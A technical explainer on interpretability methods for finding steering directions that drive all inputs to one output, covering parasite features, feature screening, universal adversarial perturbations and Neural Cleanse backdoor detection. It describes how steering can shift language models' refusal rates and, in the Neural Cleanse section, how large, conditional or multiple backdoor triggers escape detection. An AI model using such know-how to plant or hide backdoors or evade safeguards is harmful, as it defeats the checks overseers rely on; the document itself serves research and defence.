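The value of u · h differs by √2 between the two subjects, so inserting the woman's value into "the man" adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0.5). The verb changes to "are". Inserting the man's value into "the woman" gives (0, −1.5), and the verb stays singular. The model doesn't use gender to choose the verb, but a researcher who saw only these results would conclude that it uses singular verbs for masculine subjects and plural verbs for feminine ones. The verb changes because the test takes the gender difference from a neuron that has no effect on the verb and adds it along a direction that does.

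Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that some invertible linear map can always create one if three conditions hold: one direction cleanly separates the inputs by the first property, another direction controls the output, and the inputs of each kind lie close enough together compared with their distance from the point where the output changes. The two directions may be perpendicular. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

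They also found parasite features in real models. In Pythia 1B, they trained a map that made the subject's gender control the number of the verb. A more worrying case involved a seriously proposed hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using an internal signal for carrying the one. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so inserting the signal from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The trained map produced this kind of change on many sums. But removing the two-dimensional plane it used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1%. The plane could therefore control the answer even though accuracy hardly depended on it. They acknowledge that other parts of the network may have compensated.

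These experiments swap values between inputs and learn the map from data, whereas an attractor test adds the same vector to every input. Sutter and colleagues only speculate that linear classifiers and SAEs could produce similar mixtures. Adding a vector is in one way simpler, because the vector needs no information about the input and can work through the verb direction alone. If an SAE merged the two directions above into one feature, people would find it most active on feminine subjects and call it "female subject". Steering with it would make every verb plural, and the feature could pass the attractor test. People could then correctly conclude that the feature leads to plural verbs, but wrongly infer from its name that the model links women with plurals.

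Sutter and colleagues moved representations to every part of the two-dimensional plane and mapped the resulting outputs. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the inputs differed along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other, so all the unsteered inputs lay together in a region where the output stayed the same.

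The same idea applies to a candidate attractor without steering. If the network normally uses the direction to produce "lantern", ordinary images with a high v · h should get higher logits for "lantern" than similar images with a low one. The direction u in the constructed example would fail this test, because "the woman" scores higher on u than "the man" but still takes a singular verb. A positive result could reflect only a correlation, so this check does not replace the removal test described earlier for adversarial directions.

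## Finding such directions without steering each one

The full test takes too much computation to run on a whole dictionary. In the worked example, testing each feature at five strengths on 200 images took 1,000 runs of the network. Testing all 49,152 features in Joseph and colleagues' CLIP dictionary would take about 49 million runs, plus more for the random directions. It is more practical to screen every feature with a measure that needs less computation, then run the full test only on the most promising ones.

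Several existing predictors need little compute, but nobody designed them to find attractor features. Most predict whether a direction promotes a particular word or behaviour, not whether it does so for every input.

### Projecting a direction through the readout

When a direction v is added just before a linear readout, the score of each output k changes at the rate w_k · v, where w_k is that output's vector of readout weights. As the push gets stronger, the output with the highest rate eventually has the highest score. Multiplying the readout's weight matrix by the matrix of dictionary directions gives this rate for every feature and output at once, without running the model on any inputs.

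A feature's highest rate alone is a poor guide to the steering strength required. Suppose one feature raises "dragon" by 0.9 per unit of strength and "lizard" by 0.85, while another raises "dragon" by 0.5 and nothing else by more than 0.1. On an image where "lizard" starts 2 points ahead of "dragon", the first feature needs a strength of 2 / 0.05 = 40 to close the gap. The second needs at most 2 / 0.4 = 5, although it raises "dragon" by less per unit. A search for attractors should therefore rank features by the difference between their highest and second-highest rates, relative to their length.

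At earlier layers the same calculation is only an approximation, because it skips all the layers in between. Researchers call it the logit lens. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested how well it predicts steering. For each of 24 pairs of concepts, he subtracted the average representation of prompts with other answers from that of prompts with the target answer. He then added this difference to the prompts with other answers and measured how much the probability of the target token rose. The weight that the projected direction put on the target token had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with this rise in three language models. (A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put all the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.)

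Billa found a slightly better measure by applying the readout to the unsteered representations at each layer and counting how often the correct answer already ranked first. The highest share at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across five models. This measure can indicate which concepts to steer and at which layer, but it can't rank thousands of unlabelled features because it requires prompts with known answers.

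Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both the measure and the steering effect are near zero. Without those concepts, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, though it stays at 0.84 or higher in three other models. The concept pairs also had matching formats, and when Billa instead compared five dissimilar tasks, such as arithmetic and geography, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

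One direction that failed, for odd and even numbers, hardly raised the probability of its target token, "odd", which ranked only 13,440th in the direction's projection. The projection correctly predicted this failure, but the accuracy measure did not. Another failed direction, for gender, did point at its target, "she", but raised its probability by only 0.012. Billa's explanation is that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. This seems incomplete, since 0.4 is still far from 1.

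The projection can miss directions that work through later layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the readout recovered none of the correct answers for the five tasks in the first 16 layers. Adding a "Paris" direction at the middle layer had no effect on prompts about London, but adding it at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". However, Billa could steer another model's refusals from its middle layer, so a middle layer is not always too early for steering.

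Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied the projection to whole dictionaries. A feature passed if its ten most promoted tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its projection was concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features passed in the early layers, but over half did in the last layer. Liu and Deng then removed passing features on prompts where those features were active. In 88–100% of pairs, this changed the logit of the feature's top token more than removing a non-passing feature of matched length did. The projection therefore identifies features that affect particular tokens, but removing a feature at its natural strength is a much smaller change than the push in an attractor test.

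The random directions in the full test need to go through the same screening as the features, or the comparison will be biased toward the features. It takes little compute to project as many random directions as there are features and steer only with those that score best in the screening.

### One steered pass on a neutral prompt

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, combine the projection with a single steering run. Their output score for a feature takes four steps:

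1. Project the feature through the readout and list its 20 most promoted tokens.
2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's coefficient by ten times the largest coefficient active at that layer.
3. Find the listed token that now ranks highest among all possible next tokens. Call its rank r and its probability p.
4. Compute P = (1 − r/V) · p, where V is the size of the vocabulary, and subtract the value of P without steering.

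On a neutral prompt, the unsteered value is usually close to zero, so one steered pass is enough. The rank also makes little difference, since with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, even a rank of 100 lowers the score by only 0.04%. The output score is therefore almost exactly the highest probability among the listed tokens.

Arad and colleagues computed the score for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, then had the steered models continue 50 short prompts. Without filtering, continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a feature's list. Keeping only features with a score above 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no difference. High scores were rare in the first half of the layers and common in the last third, but filtering also helped within the later layers, so the improvement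 did not come only from selecting late layers.

This test uses the same list of tokens to select the features and to judge the result. AxBench, a benchmark in which another language model grades the steered text, is a more independent check. Arad and colleagues' average grade on AxBench with their unfiltered features was 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. Keeping only features with a score of at least 0.1 raised it to 0.546 (1.9-fold) and 0.470 (1.2-fold). The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement because it compares these results with the lower grades that the benchmark's creators had reported for SAE features.

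The output score also has two weaknesses as a way to find attractors. First, it is based only on tokens that the projection already promotes. For example, a feature in layer 8 that promotes forms of the word "primary" has an output score of only 0.000005, but when Arad and colleagues steered strongly with it, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". This feature could be an attractor despite its low score. Second, the score uses a single prompt, which isn't enough to tell whether different inputs lead to the same output.

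Both problems are easy to fix by steering with each feature on ten unrelated prompts instead of one, and counting how often the most common next token appears, whatever it is. This small version of the full test takes ten passes per feature. The strength should be lower than the one Arad and colleagues used, because many ordinary directions may already cause collapse at ten times the largest coefficient.

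Their results provide little evidence about how well the score predicts collapse. Because they wanted coherent text, they excluded steering strengths at which the continuations contained more than three listed tokens on average. An attractor feature that repeats one word would often exceed this limit.

### Crowded directions

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that dictionary features with many close neighbours often need less steering strength to change a model's behaviour than relatively isolated ones. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary, which can be computed without running the model.

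The likely reason is interference, meaning that a push along one direction also moves the representation along neighbouring directions. This helps if those directions promote the same behaviour.

Khan and colleagues selected 75 to 300 features per setting that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. For each feature, they found the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by ten percentage points. The table shows the rank correlation between crowding and this coefficient among features that produced such an increase. A negative value means that more crowded features tended to need a smaller coefficient.

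| Model | Layer (depth) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 (77%) | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 (85%) | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 (92%) | −0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 (48%) | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 (86%) | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 (47%) | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 (72%) | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 (50%) | about 0.01 |

The relationship is moderate at best, and it is useful only for ranking features. A regression predicting the size of the coefficient from crowding explained almost none of the variation. The weak result at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B may also be due to the experimental setup, because the same coefficients steered about 2.5 times as strongly there as at layer 22, and the text often became incoherent.

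In Qwen3-8B, crowding did not usefully rank the features that worked. It did help predict which features reached the threshold, but in the opposite direction, since the features that failed tended to be more crowded. A rule that favours crowded features could therefore discard good candidates in a new model.

In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were also about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. This supports the explanation that neighbours make a feature easier to steer when they promote the same behaviour. Crowding alone therefore does not predict which output a feature leads to. A feature with unrelated neighbours might disturb the network at low steering strength without driving different inputs to the same output.

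Crowding also has drawbacks. In GPT-2 small, Duan found that steering with more crowded features disturbed more features in a later layer (rank correlation 0.47). In Pythia-70M, more crowded features had less consistent effects across contexts (−0.36), which suggests they are less likely to be attractors. The best predictor of how many features were disturbed differed between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it was the total size of the steered feature's projection onto the logits.

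### Ranking by gradient instead of activation

People often choose a feature to steer with because it is active when a behaviour occurs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple example of how this can fail. Suppose two coordinates of a representation always have the same value, but the network computes its output from only the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone has no effect.

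Gradient attribution instead estimates the effect of a push from the network's slopes. For an output score F, such as the log-probability of an answer, the attribution of direction v is

average over inputs of v · ∇F(h)

where ∇F(h) is the gradient, a list of the slopes of F along each coordinate of the representation. If F is a logit, the gradient is one row of the Jacobian. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradient for one input at about the cost of a few ordinary runs. Its dot products with the dictionary directions then give the attribution of every feature at once.

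Guo and colleagues compared attribution with two activation-based rankings on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as recalling capitals and simple addition. One ranking used a statistical test of how important a feature's activation is for predicting the output. The other used the slope of a line fitted to the feature's activation and the output. They checked whether each method ranked the feature with the largest steering effect per unit of strength first in each of 28 combinations of model and task. Random guessing would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28 on average.

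| Size of the push | Importance test | Fitted slope | Gradient attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| 10 standard deviations | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| The feature's highest activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 times the highest activation | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 times the highest activation | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The activation-based rankings did no better than chance at any strength. Attribution was perfect for small pushes but close to chance at five times the highest activation, where slopes at the starting point no longer describe the network's behavior. Strong steering often goes beyond the range where these slopes are accurate, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation.

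The comparison is limited because the researchers designed it after seeing their main results, the candidates had already passed the importance test, and the attributions came from the same prompts as the steering effects. They ran a fairer comparison with ablation, choosing up to ten features on some prompts and setting them to zero on others. In all 28 combinations, the sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than the sets chosen by correlation or fitted slope. They had a larger effect than the sets chosen by the importance test in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was not statistically clear.

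Attribution also requires choosing an output in advance, and averaging over inputs can hide disagreement. A direction that raises the "lantern" logit by 9 per unit on one image and lowers it by 3 on two others has a higher average than one that raises it by 0.9 on all three, though only the second has a consistent effect. When searching for attractors, it is therefore better to keep the value for each input and look for directions that raise the chosen logit, relative to competing logits, on nearly every input. It also helps to compute gradients at several points along the push, because a region where small pushes have no effect can lie next to a sharp boundary.

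### Singular vectors of the Jacobian

The methods so far choose from a list of directions. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, instead compute a direction from the network itself. They look for the small change to an image that most changes the output of a hidden layer. If J(x) is the Jacobian of that layer for image x, a push v changes the layer's output by about J(x)v. In the simplest version, the search maximises

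average over images of |J(x)v|², with |v| = 1

The solution is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of the average of JᵀJ. For a single image, this is the Jacobian's top singular vector. Khrulkov and Oseledets use a more general version that allows other measures of the size of the pattern and of its effect, such as the largest change to any pixel.

The Jacobian J of a hidden layer can have billions of entries, but the power method doesn't require writing it out. The method starts with a random vector v, computes JᵀJv for each image, averages the results, rescales the average to length one and repeats. At each step, the component along the top eigenvector of the average JᵀJ grows relative to the others.

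Using only 64 images, Khrulkov and Oseledets built perturbations that changed the predictions for more than 60% of 50,000 images. The perturbations also worked on other networks. The search uses no labels and does not optimize for changed predictions. Evidently, a direction that strongly disturbs a hidden layer for a few images often does so for most others. Later methods such as FG-UAP change a larger share of predictions with even fewer images. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) also limits how many pixels the perturbation may change.

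The formula's main weakness for finding attractors is that it measures how much a layer changes but not in which direction. Suppose a push changes one coordinate of the layer by +2 for half the images and −2 for the other half. Its average squared effect is 4, while a push that changes the coordinate by +1.8 for every image has an average squared effect of 3.24. The search ranks the first push higher, although the second is more likely to lead to a common output.

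Averaging the Jacobians before squaring would fix this example. The first push would then have an average effect of 0 and the second 1.8, so the second would rank higher. The direction with the largest average effect is the top singular vector of the average Jacobian. One could compute it for the logits instead of a hidden layer, after subtracting each image's average logit, because raising all the logits equally doesn't change the predictions. This would target pushes that change the predictions of many images in the same way, at least at low strength.

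### Searching label by label: Neural Cleanse

Another approach is to find, for each possible output, the smallest change that would make the network give that output for every input. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019 with Neural Cleanse, a method for detecting backdoors in image classifiers. A backdoored network typically gives one label to any image that contains a trigger, such as a small yellow square, so the change needed to reach that label should be unusually small.

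For each label, the method searches for a pattern p and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The changed image is

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. The search minimises the classifier's error in assigning the target label to the changed images, plus a penalty on the size of the change, measured as the sum of the mask. Since the pattern partly replaces the image, the change is closer to clamping a feature than to adding a fixed vector.

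The method then looks for labels with abnormally small changes. It takes the median size, finds each label's distance from it, and takes the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD. The outlier score is

score = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor of 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. A label is suspicious if its size is below the median and its score is above 2.

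For example, a classifier with five labels could have these invented sizes, in pixels:

| Label | Size | Distance from median | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 80 | 8 | 0.45 |
| Tulip | 60 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Violin | 84 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Pizza | 12 | 60 | 3.37 |

The median size is 72. The distances in order are 0, 8, 12, 12 and 60, so the MAD is 12 and the denominator is about 17.8. Pizza has a score of 60 / 17.8, or 3.37, and is the only suspicious label.

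The method can miss backdoors. If the trigger covers 70 pixels instead of 12, the size for "pizza" doesn't stand out from those for other labels. If the trigger works only on pictures of trucks, a change that sends all images to "pizza" may need to be as large as in a clean network. The method can also fail when a network has several backdoors. With sizes of 12, 14, 16, 80 and 84, the median is 16 and the MAD is 4, so the three small labels have scores below 1. The two clean labels are the outliers, but the method flags only sizes below the median.

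It can also raise false alarms. If pizza needed 30 pixels in a clean network, its score would be 2.4. When the sizes are close together, a slight difference is enough to make a label suspicious. With sizes of 66, 70, 72, 73 and 75, the smallest is only 8% below the median but scores 2.02. In a classifier with 1,000 labels whose sizes follow a bell curve, about 23 labels would count as suspicious by chance.

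A naturally dominant label, such as "brain coral" in VGG-16, is especially likely to cause a false alarm, because many images reach it easily even in a network no one has tampered with. Comparing the suspect network with a clean one trained on the same data may help. If the same label is easy to reach in both, the cause is probably the data or the network's design. But dominant labels can differ even between clean networks, so a label that is easy to reach only in the suspect network is not proof of tampering.

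The origin of the shortcut doesn't matter when looking for attractors, so a false alarm about a backdoor may be a useful candidate. The same search also works inside a network. For each output, one can look for the shortest vector that, when added to the representations of diverse inputs, sends nearly all of them to that output. This takes one search per output instead of one test per feature, which is manageable for a classifier with 1,000 classes but takes far more compute for a language model with a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of tokens. The resulting vectors need the same test as any other candidate, but with a different control. Because each vector is optimised for its effect, it will almost always have a stronger effect than an unoptimised random direction. Comparing the lengths of the vectors for different outputs is more informative, because they were all optimised in the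 same way.
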